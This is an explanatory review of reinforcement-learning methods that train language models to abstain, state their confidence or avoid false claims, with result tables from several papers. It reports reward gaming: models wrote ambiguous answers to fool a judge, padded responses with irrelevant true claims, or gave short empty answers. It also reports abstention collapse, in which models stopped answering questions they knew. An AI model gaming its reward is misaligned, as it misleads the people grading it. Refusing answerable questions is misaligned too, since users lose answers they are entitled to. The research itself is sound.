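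TruthRL uses a ternary reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows the advantages for three example groups.

| Group of eight | Reward | Right | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 2 abstentions, 4 wrong | Binary | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 right, 2 abstentions, 4 wrong | Ternary | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 4 right, 2 abstentions, 2 wrong | Ternary | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
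| 0 right, 2 abstentions, 6 wrong | Binary | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0 right, 2 abstentions, 6 wrong | Ternary | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |

In the first group, the binary reward discourages abstention as strongly as it discourages a wrong answer. The ternary reward encourages abstention exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, so it encourages abstention on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones.

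Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR* that this amounts to a fixed threshold of 50%. A model that follows the reward perfectly withholds every answer that is more likely wrong than right. It loses some accuracy by design, because a minority of those answers would have been right.

### What TruthRL gained and lost

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages. The models could read the pages in one setting and answered from memory in the other. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on CRAG.

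| Model and setting | Before training | Binary reward | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, memory | 40.1 / 44.5 / 15.4 | 42.8 / 57.2 / 0.0 | 38.7 / 16.3 / 45.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, web pages | 48.8 / 43.5 / 7.7 | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, memory | 30.6 / 48.1 / 21.3 | 35.3 / 64.5 / 0.2 | 24.9 / 8.7 / 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web pages | 49.0 / 38.4 / 12.6 | 53.7 / 45.3 / 1.0 | 50.4 / 17.3 / 32.3 |

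With web pages, the ternary reward more than halved the wrong answers and raised the number of right ones. The binary column is the better comparison because it shows the results of the same training when abstaining earns nothing extra. Compared with the binary models, the ternary models gave 3 to 10 points fewer right answers and 20 to 56 points fewer wrong ones. If their other answers stayed the same, only 9% to 16% of the answers they gave up were right. That is far below 50%, so most of the lost right answers seem to have been lucky guesses rather than answers the models knew.

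Two further tests support this reading. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the ternary Llama abstained on 84.5% and was wrong on the rest, while the binary version was wrong on nearly all of them. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, which it had not trained on, it abstained on only 2.7% and got 84.6% right. (A model that Wei and colleagues trained by R-Tuning abstained on 91% of the same problems.)

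The trained model's behavior depended heavily on how its answers were judged. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to decide whether an answer was correct. When they used a simple rule-based check instead, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. The rule-based check probably marks many good answers as wrong because of their wording, so the model earns less reward for answering than it should.

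A lenient judge causes the opposite problem. Gao and colleagues found that when a language model sorted responses into right, wrong and abstained, the model in training learned to write ambiguous responses. The judge marked these as right if they contained the right answer and as abstentions if they didn't. The researchers therefore searched for phrases such as "I don't know" first and sent only the rest to the judge.

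### Changing the price of abstention

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and abstaining earns *a*, then answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues tested three values of *a* on Llama, which was given web pages.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
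| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1. Raising it to 0.5 cut wrong answers by another 3.6 points and right answers by another 6.1, so about 63% of the answers given up in that step were right. This is consistent with the reward, since those answers should lie between 50% and 75% confidence.

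Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward for abstaining, but they rank the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the reward used in the zero setting. For a user who values an abstention at half a point, the model trained with 0.5 does better, scoring about 51.6 compared with 49.2 for the model trained with 0.

Some models respond much more abruptly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four values for abstention on two small models, using medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". The cells again show the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

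| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Neither model abstained at −0.5, which makes sense because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time and so breaks even. Granite then went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining. Its overall accuracy was a little under 50%. If a model can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, each answer has about the same chance of being right as its overall accuracy, so once the break-even point rises above that accuracy, the best policy is to abstain on everything. Qwen could evidently tell its good answers from its bad ones better, so its abstentions increased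 gradually. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little, but Granite's jump is far too large to be noise.

The reward can also have no effect at all. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never abstained before training, and reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 left its abstention rate at zero. GRPO can only strengthen responses that the model already produces now and then. Jha and colleagues got around this by first fine-tuning the model on data in which a random 30% of the answers said "I don't know". It then abstained on 39% of problems, but got only 35% right, against 66% for the version without this step, and its wrong answers fell by just 8 points. (The two versions also had different abstention rewards.)

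A developer can instead keep the reward for abstention at zero and raise the penalty for errors. Mohamadi, Wang and Li call this Reinforced Hesitation in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025). They first tried stating the penalty in the prompt, with 11 models available in 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when the prompt set the penalty at 100 points, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions.

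They then trained a separate copy of a small Qwen model for each penalty, using logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

- With no penalty, the model was wrong on about 15% of puzzles and almost never abstained.
- With a penalty of 1, it was wrong on less than 2%. It abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones.
- With a penalty of 10, abstention on the easier puzzles shot up to 97% around step 80 of training and returned to 10% by step 300.
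- With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

Because of the temporary spike, a developer who stopped at step 80 would have concluded that the penalty had ruined the model. The run with a penalty of 20 shows that recovery isn't guaranteed.

On harder competition mathematics, a penalty of 1 reduced a larger Qwen model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and its right answers only from 88.6% to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers further, to 2.75%, but right answers fell to about 63%. Roughly 88% of the answers given up when the penalty rose from 1 to 10 were right. This heavy loss follows from the size of the penalty, because a penalty of 10 rewards answering only when the model is at least 91% sure.

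Mohamadi and colleagues recovered most of these answers by using several models in turn, starting with the most cautious. When one model abstains, the question passes to a less cautious one. This chain answered 90.0% of the mathematics problems correctly, with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. However, it loses most of the protection against errors because the last model always answers, and it was wrong on about 10% of problems.

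### The abstention trap

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with the ternary reward on Natural Questions, without web pages or written reasoning. Abstentions rose quickly in the first steps while correct answers fell. To find out why, they sampled groups of eight answers from the model before this training and examined the groups that could train it to abstain more or less often. Most of these contained only wrong answers and abstentions.

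In such a group, abstaining always has a positive advantage, as the last row of the GRPO table shows. Any reward for abstaining that is higher than the reward for a wrong answer has the same effect, for the reason He and colleagues found.

Abstaining is a sensible response to these questions. The harm comes from shared parameters, since an update that makes "I don't know" more likely on one question also makes it more likely on others, including some the model could learn to answer. If the model abstains all eight times, the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the reward can't make abstention less likely. With a batch size of 64 (the number of examples behind each update), Llama reached 100% abstention and stopped learning. Larger batches made the early loss of accuracy less severe. Wei and colleagues also used a batch size of 64 but saw no such collapse, so the ternary reward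 doesn't always lead to one.

### KARL's conditional reward

KARL makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other answers in the group.

| Group | Right | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No right answer | – | +1 | −1 |

KARL rewards abstention only where the model lacks the answer. Wei and colleagues had tried something similar with labels fixed before training, and it slightly lowered their score. KARL re-estimates what the model knows each time a question comes up, so the estimate stays current as the model trains.

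On its own, this reward would still favour abstention in groups with no right answer, so Gao and colleagues split training into two stages. In the first, a random half of the questions use the conditional reward and the other half use a binary one. Under the binary reward, a group with only wrong answers and abstentions has no effect on training, which leaves the model freer to practise recalling answers. In the second stage, all questions use the conditional reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

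The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, including versions of KARL with parts changed.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| KARL, no binary rewards in first stage | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
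| KARL, only binary rewards in first stage | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0.0% |

The last two rows show why the mixture matters. Without binary rewards, the result was close to the ternary one. With only binary rewards in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining entirely, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. The choice of training questions can also suppress abstention. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama only on questions it already answered correctly about 90% of the time, it abstained on 0.5% of the test questions.

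### Which method is best depends on the cost of an error

Gao and colleagues emphasise that KARL gave 4.0 points more right answers than the prompted model. Binary training gave 17.6 points more than the prompted model, so KARL fell 13.6 points short of what the same model could have reached by always answering. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. A model then scores R − cW.

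- The binary model gives 13.6 points more right answers than KARL and 27.0 points more wrong ones. The two tie at c = 13.6/27.0, or about 0.5.
- KARL gives 7.8 points more right answers than the ternary model and 5.2 points more wrong ones. They tie at c = 7.8/5.2 = 1.5.

Of the three, the binary model is therefore best when the penalty for an error is less than about half the value of a right answer, KARL is best between that point and 1.5 times the value, and the ternary model is best above 1.5 times. When c is greater than about 3, even the ternary model scores below zero, so a model that never answered would beat all of them. The prompted model is never the best, because the binary model gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

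The ternary reward corresponds to c = 1. At this setting KARL scores 26.0 and the ternary model 23.4, so ternary training did not maximise the reward it was trained on. KARL scores higher in seven of the eight combinations of two models and four tests. The exception is Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, where the ternary model scores 6.8 and KARL 2.1. In the other seven, part of the lost accuracy came from the training method.

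### When one right answer in eight counts as knowledge

KARL treats a question as solvable if at least one answer in the group is right. This is a milder form of the flaw in Wei and colleagues' rule with 256 samples. If the model has a 10% chance of being right on each of eight independent attempts, at least one will be right 57% of the time. In those groups an abstention gets −1, the same as a wrong answer, even though the model would answer wrongly nine times out of ten.

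We can estimate the threshold this implies. Suppose the other seven responses in the group all attempt an answer, each with chance q of being right. Abstaining earns 1 if all seven are wrong and −1 otherwise, so it has the higher expected reward when

(1 − q)⁷ > q,

which means when q is below about 20%. (This leaves out the division by the standard deviation.) A reward with a 20% threshold suits a pub quiz better than a question about medicine. It also means that KARL's advantage in accuracy over the ternary model comes partly from asking for less caution, and not only from avoiding the trap.

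The threshold also depends on group size, which has nothing to do with the user's needs. By the same calculation, it is about 32% for groups of four and 13% for groups of sixteen. Llama did abstain more, on about 57% of questions, when Gao and colleagues used groups of four. But groups of sixteen gave almost the same result as groups of eight, so the calculation captures only part of what happens in training.

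Pan and colleagues use a graded rule to avoid a sharp line between solvable and unsolvable questions. They keep the ternary reward but add 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, where p is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. Abstaining therefore gains 0.5 when a quarter of the attempts were right, a case in which KARL would punish it, and loses 0.5 when three quarters were right. They add this term after the usual normalisation because including it in the reward also weakened the training signal for rare right answers and lowered average accuracy by 0.76 points.

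Pan and colleagues' method beat TruthRL on only 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 test sets, measured by a score that combines how many of the model's abstentions were warranted with how many unanswerable questions it declined to answer. They trained each model just once and did not compare their method with KARL.

### Collapse on questions the model can answer

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, gave the collapse a mathematical explanation in August 2026. They treat the choice to answer as a gate. The model answers with probability

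p = 1/(1 + e^−v),

where training adjusts v. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c.

In the simplest version, all questions share one v. If answering everything loses D points on average, the reward pushes v down with a force of D · p(1 − p). The penalty for drifting from the starting model should pull v back up, but its force is also multiplied by p(1 − p), so both forces weaken as the model stops answering. With everything else equal, they are about 250 times weaker at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5.

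While the downward push is the stronger of the two, p falls at a rate of roughly D · p², which gives

p ≈ 1/(D · t)

after training for a time t. The average reward is −D · p, so it rises towards zero like −1/t. A developer watching the reward would see steady improvement while the model was falling silent. Che and colleagues prove a version of this law, up to logarithmic factors, for a gate that can respond to differences between questions but only within limits.

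Collapse depends on those limits, because if every question had its own v, the model would learn to answer the good ones and abstain on the bad ones. Collapse happens only if answering everything loses points on average, questions share a limited control over the gate, and abstaining is one of the actions that training rewards.

GRPO adds another distortion when a model rarely answers. A typical informative group then has one answer and seven abstentions, and the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. The algorithm therefore acts as if the penalty were 1 and the confidence threshold 50%. A developer who set the penalty at 4.5 to demand 82% confidence would train the model to answer even when it is only 60% sure.

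To test the theory, Che and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. The model had to begin each reply with one of two tokens, one that started an answer and one that refused and ended the reply. They then measured the gate on 500 other questions that the model could answer well.

Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When forced to answer the same questions, the model still got 94% to 97% right, so nearly all the answers it withheld were ones it knew. In a control run that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so the losses on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones.

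A model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps, but after about 6,000 steps it began to answer again. Its median probability on the easy questions returned to 1.0, though the average was only 0.65. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how likely such a recovery is.

The experiments were designed to meet the theory's conditions: answering every question was a losing strategy on the training mixture, and the model made an artificial choice between answering and abstaining at the first token. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided the outcome the theory predicts because its training questions didn't meet the first condition. That may be true when the models were given web pages, since Llama was then right more often than wrong. Without web pages, both of Wei and colleagues' models were wrong more often than right on the test questions, yet after training they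 still answered a third to a half of them. A free-form model that reasons before deciding may control whether it answers or abstains better than the theory assumes.

### Answering every question with a stated confidence

Developers can avoid this kind of collapse by taking abstention out of training. The model answers every question and states how sure it is, and the application later hides answers below a threshold of the user's choice. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models this way with the reward

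y − (s − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the stated confidence. This is the formula that comes from averaging the reward over all thresholds, so honest reporting earns the most. Its second term is known as the Brier score.

One might worry that a model could earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, since that makes its confidence perfectly accurate. The first term prevents this. If an answer has chance p of being right and the model reports p honestly, the expected reward is

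p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which rises with p, so a better answer always earns more. Without the first term, the expected reward would be −p(1 − p), and an answer with a 10% chance would earn −0.09 while a certainly wrong one would earn 0. Damani and colleagues show that another common measure, the logarithmic score, fails even with the first term. Under it, an answer with a 10% chance would earn about −0.23 on average, again less than a certainly wrong one.

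They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, each given with eight paragraphs. Each answer required two paragraphs, but both were missing for a third of the training questions and one was missing for another third. "Other tests" is the average over six collections on different subjects. Separation means the same as in Leng and colleagues' results (0.5 is chance).

| Training | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | Separation | Other tests: right | Calibration error | Separation |
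|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Binary reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for accuracy and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the new reward lowered accuracy by less than one point and nearly eliminated calibration error. It also raised separation from chance level to 0.69, which matters more for abstention than the calibration gain does. Leng and colleagues' repairs had produced no such gain in separation. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, since asking the binary-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

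On mathematics, the method matched binary training in accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Damani and colleagues also tried a short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand to improve the written analyses of uncertainty. That version had the best calibration, but its accuracy on non-mathematical tests fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. They suspect the fine-tuning made it forget other skills.

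A calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar subjects is still large. On those subjects, the models' confidence in mutually exclusive answers also often added up to more than 100%. A user who sets an 80% confidence threshold there can't count on 80% of the answers that meet it being right.

Che and colleagues recommend repairing collapse with a similar reward that puts twice the weight on being right. With equal weights, the expected reward is p², which is nearly flat when p is close to zero, so the model gains little from improving its answers to the hardest questions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with the doubled weight on the same mixture that had previously made it stop answering. The share of questions on which its confidence exceeded the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, a simple classifier read the confidence from the model's internal activity,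 so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have stated it in words.

Wei and colleagues object that a model that always answers will still hallucinate, however well calibrated it is. This is true if users see every answer, but an application can hide the doubtful ones and show abstentions instead. The same trained model can then serve applications that tolerate different amounts of error, such as a pub quiz and a pharmacy.

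Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on competition mathematics, applying thresholds to a model trained to state its confidence. This model did as well as Reinforced Hesitation when errors carried no penalty, but worse at every other penalty, especially the high ones. Reinforced Hesitation had an advantage, however, because it used a separately trained model for each penalty. When the researchers trained a single model to follow a penalty stated in the prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models.

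## Training long answers to be true: effects on detail, fluency and other skills

An application can hide a short answer when the model's confidence is too low. In a long answer, such as a biography, the model can leave out a date that has low confidence and keep the rest. However, the model can also appear accurate by including very few claims.

### Two short biographies

Suppose two models write about the same scientist. The first makes 10 claims, of which 9 are true, and the second makes 24, of which 18 are true. Their *precision*, the share of claims that are true, is 90% and 75% respectively. For long answers, "hallucination rate" usually means the share of claims that are not true, here 10% and 25%, rather than a share of questions.

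The second biography contains nine more true claims and five more false ones. If a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses c points, the first biography scores 9 − c and the second scores 18 − 6c. The scores are equal at c = 1.8, so a reader who would deduct less than that for each false claim should prefer the second biography, despite its lower precision.

Suppose that one model wrote the second biography before training and the first one after it. It dropped 14 claims, of which 9 (64%) were true, compared with 75% of all claims in the second biography, so it chose what to drop only slightly better than chance. With perfect judgement it would have dropped only the six false claims and kept all 18 true ones. Precision rises in both cases, and only the number of true claims shows the difference.

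Many papers therefore use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and a form of recall, min(S/K, 1), where S is the number of supported claims and K is the number a good answer should contain. With K = 20, the short biography scores 0.60 and the long one 0.82. With K = 9, the short one scores higher, 0.95 to 0.86. K is usually the median number of claims per response in some pool, so the ranking can depend on which models are in the pool.

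In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a Llama model with five published methods. One of them, FAITH, uses very short answers as training targets and produced an extreme result. Its model averaged 0.6 claims per biography and had the highest precision, 37.4%. The original model's precision was 35.1%, but it gave 12.0 supported claims per biography, compared with 0.4 for the FAITH model.

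### Rewarding each true claim

Xilun Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a graded reward to prevent this. They used VeriScore, a procedure in which a language model splits a response into claims and checks each one against web search results. For a response with T claims, F of them supported, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ · ln(1 + F) + μ · B.

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. B is 1 if a language model picks the response over one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are weights.

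The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also discourages very short answers. A single true claim scores 0.5, while nine true claims out of nine score 0.9. On this term, the shorter biography scores 0.82 and the longer one 0.72, so the longer one scores higher on the first two terms combined only if λ exceeds about 0.15.

The third term is needed because true claims can be irrelevant. In an early experiment, the model, when asked who Leon Wildes is, replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding ten correct but irrelevant facts to the short biography would raise its first term from 0.82 to 0.90 without telling the reader anything more about the scientist.

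The table shows each term's effect on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over six tests. "Preferred" is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's response over the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
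| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The third row has the highest precision and more supported claims than any row except the last, yet GPT-4o judged its responses the worst. Xilun Chen and colleagues found that general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated both numbers. Precision and the number of supported claims can therefore show when a model's answers contain too little information, but not when they are padded.

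### One reward for the whole response

Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave up scoring individual claims. Their method, binary retrieval-augmented reward, works as follows:

1. Before training, GPT-4.1 picks real user requests whose answers contain checkable facts. A web search finds up to ten pages for each, and the researchers discard requests with fewer than three.
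2. During training, the model writes eight responses to each request.
3. For each response, a search program selects the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages.
4. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole response with these passages. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none.
5. GRPO updates the model, with a penalty for drifting from the original.

The first biography has one error and the second has six, so both score 0. A biography with no errors scores 1 whether it makes 3 claims or 30, so padding doesn't raise the score. "I don't know" also scores 1, and an invented detail doesn't lower the score if the passages neither confirm nor contradict it.

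Under this reward alone, no model could score higher than one that always abstains. The break-even confidence, as defined for short answers, is 100%. Only the drift penalty and the limited length of training keep the model from abstaining every time.

The 2026 conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* proves that training with the penalty makes responses with errors less likely but preserves the relative probabilities of error-free responses. If the original model wrote one fully correct response twice as often as another, it should still do so at the optimum. A graded reward does not preserve these ratios, because it scores some fully correct responses higher than others and training amplifies the difference.

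The theorem does not guarantee that answers stay detailed. Suppose a model writes 10 claims half the time and 24 claims the other half, and each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true. About 35% of the 10-claim responses have no errors, compared with 8% of the 24-claim responses. If training removed every response with an error and changed nothing else, 81% of the remaining responses would be 10-claim responses.

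### Results for Qwen3-8B

In the long-answer results, the fall from 76.2% to 45.8% is for Biography, a set of requests for biographies. The fall from 61.9% to 37.5% is the average of Biography and WildHallucinations, which covers a wider range of people, places and things. The first two columns of the table give the share of claims that were unsupported. The PopQA and GPQA columns give W, the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly when it could abstain. AlpacaEval is a general test in which a language model compares the tested model's responses with those of a reference model.

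| Training | Biography | WildHallucinations | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 50.0% | 54.7 |
| Preference pairs | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 49.1% | 53.0 |
| Reward for general quality | 80.4% | 50.3% | 68.8% | 48.0% | 55.0 |
| Graded factuality reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.3% | 53.9 |

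On long answers, the binary reward's lead over the graded one comes almost entirely from biographies. The larger difference is on AlpacaEval, where the score fell by 1.4% with the binary reward and 22.8% with the graded one. (These are relative changes, equal to 0.8 and 12.5 points.)

That comparison may put the graded reward at a disadvantage, because Tong Chen and colleagues seem to have used VeriScore alone, without the preference term that kept the preference rate of the other team's model above 50%. When that other team rewarded precision alone, the rate fell to 43.5%.

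The claim counts are the best evidence that the binary reward improved the model's selection of claims. Before training, an average biography had 30.0 claims, of which 8.8 were correct. Afterwards it had 13.6, of which 8.6 were correct. False claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0, while correct claims fell by only 0.2. Removing the same total number of claims at random would have removed about 4.8 correct ones.

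The short answers show similar judgement. The average share of wrong answers on PopQA and GPQA fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. The published figures allow the full split to be calculated:

| Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 20.4% → 18.0% | 71.2% → 26.8% | 8.4% → 55.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 48.8% → 44.2% | 50.0% → 28.3% | 1.2% → 27.5% |

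If the model's other answers stayed the same, about 5% of the answers it stopped giving on PopQA were right, as were about 18% on GPQA. Random guessing among GPQA's four options would get 25% right. The correct answers it lost therefore look like guesses rather than things it knew. When the prompt made the model answer every question, it did as well as before training, getting 20.6% right on PopQA (20.2% before) and 48.8% on GPQA (48.2% before).

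### How models gamed the rewards

Tong Chen and colleagues compared responses to see why the graded reward lowered AlpacaEval scores. The model had learned from the graded reward to add true but irrelevant information and to make broad statements that are almost bound to be true. When asked for practical guidance, it gave more general advice than the model trained on the binary reward, whose answer was structured and specific. In another comparison, the original Qwen3-8B made mistakes about Connecticut and Rhode Island in an answer about the names of American states. After training on the binary reward, it left out the mistakes and added correct examples of states named after royalty.

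They also tried three rewards that lie between the two, and the model found a way around each:

- Giving 1 when at least half the claims had support, and 0 otherwise, still lowered general quality. A binary score is evidently not enough if it depends on counting claims.
- Counting the share of claims that the documents did not contradict led to less relevant true statements.
- Rating the whole response from 0 to 10 rewarded styles of writing that the rating model happened to favour.

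A model can earn the binary reward with short, uninformative responses. This happened when the drift penalty was too weak, and the model's AlpacaEval score fell. Raising the penalty from 0.001 to 0.003 prevented this. The main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001, though, so a safe value may differ between models, and a developer would have to search for it.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same evasion and two attempts to fix it. The first gave a bonus when a judge rated the new response more informative than the original model's. This barely increased the number of claims, perhaps because the original responses contained so many errors that the judge rated the shorter ones higher anyway. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original response, which brings back the incentive to say more whether or not it is true.

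### Whether other skills survived

Tong Chen and colleagues base their claim that the model kept its other skills on ten benchmarks. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 61.6 before binary training to 62.2 after it, while the smaller Qwen3-4B's fell from 58.7 to 58.2. None of the 8B model's scores fell by more than about 4%.

This result partly reflects the procedure, because the researchers stopped a run if any usefulness benchmark fell by more than 10%. A developer can sensibly do the same, but the final scores on those benchmarks are then not an independent check on the damage. The rule applied to every method, and it ended the graded run after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000. That run may have had less chance to reduce errors, and its reported loss on AlpacaEval was still well over 10%.

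The average also gives little weight to the tests most likely to show harm. Six of the ten tests cover mathematics, code, reasoning or following precise instructions, and the graded reward hardly changed those scores either. Scores fell on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, which judge open-ended responses. The ArenaHard score fell from 18.7 to 17.9 with binary training and to 14.9 with the graded reward.

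None of the ten benchmarks is a dedicated test of creative writing. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard may include some creative requests, but a single overall score would not reveal a loss confined to stories. Training did not protect stories directly either, because the prompts all called for checkable facts and the drift penalty applies only to responses written during training. A model could learn to write cautiously on those prompts and carry some of that caution into "Continue this story about Dr Mara Venn", and the change might not show up in either the penalty or the benchmark scores. The experiments on shared components for stories and facts make this a reasonable worry, though nobody has shown that it happened here.

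Fluency had no separate test either. The AlpacaEval judge would presumably mark down clumsy prose, and the binary model's score held up with and without a correction for length (59.4 before, 59.3 after), although its responses were shorter.

### Attempts to repeat the gains

Other teams have had much less success with these rewards. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with both rewards as baselines for their own method. The binary reward raised average precision on five tests from 60.2% to 62.7% but lowered recall from 79.4% to 76.2%, so F1 hardly changed. Precision on biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas it had more than doubled in the original experiment.

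In Llama-3.1-8B, the same reward left precision flat and raised recall from 67.7% to 81.0%, so the model learned to say more rather than less. The two papers used different judges, and a team promoting a rival method has little reason to tune its baselines well. But these factors should not erase a gain that large, and it needs independent replication.

Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B with the graded reward but did not test the binary one. Biography precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The original paper reported a rise in precision from 25.9% to 47.1%, with more supported claims. The new run used only a tenth of the original training and updated a small add-on instead of the whole model, so it is weak evidence of how well the full method works.

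They then compared all five methods on the same tests. Apart from the FAITH model, which wrote almost nothing, only the model trained with the graded reward improved significantly on the untrained model, and only on biographies, where its F1 rose by 0.017 after irrelevant claims were removed. That model put true but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. The other models that wrote at length did so at least as often, so in this short run the reward did not prevent padding but did not visibly increase it.

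The measurements are unreliable. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points, because the procedure counts a true claim as unsupported if no retrieved text supports it. That drop is larger than most of the improvements reported for these methods, so precision figures from different papers are not comparable.

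### Letting the user choose the accuracy

All these methods fix one balance between accuracy and detail during training. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, let the user set it with a percentage in the prompt, such as 90%. To make training examples, they started from biographies by Mistral-7B:

1. GPT-4 splits a biography into single facts.
2. Mistral judges each fact true or false, and the probability it gives to "True" serves as its confidence.
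3. The procedure removes the least confident facts, one at a time, until the share of correct facts among the rest reaches the target. Wikipedia decides which facts are correct.
4. GPT-4 joins the remaining facts into fluent text.

Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% gave 3,302 training examples about 450 people. With perfect confidence scores, the procedure could take the biography in which 18 of 24 claims were true and make it 90% true by removing four false claims. It would also remove many true claims if the scores were poor.

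The next table shows how often biographies of 183 other people reached the target.

| Method | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Target in the prompt, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Target in the prompt, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

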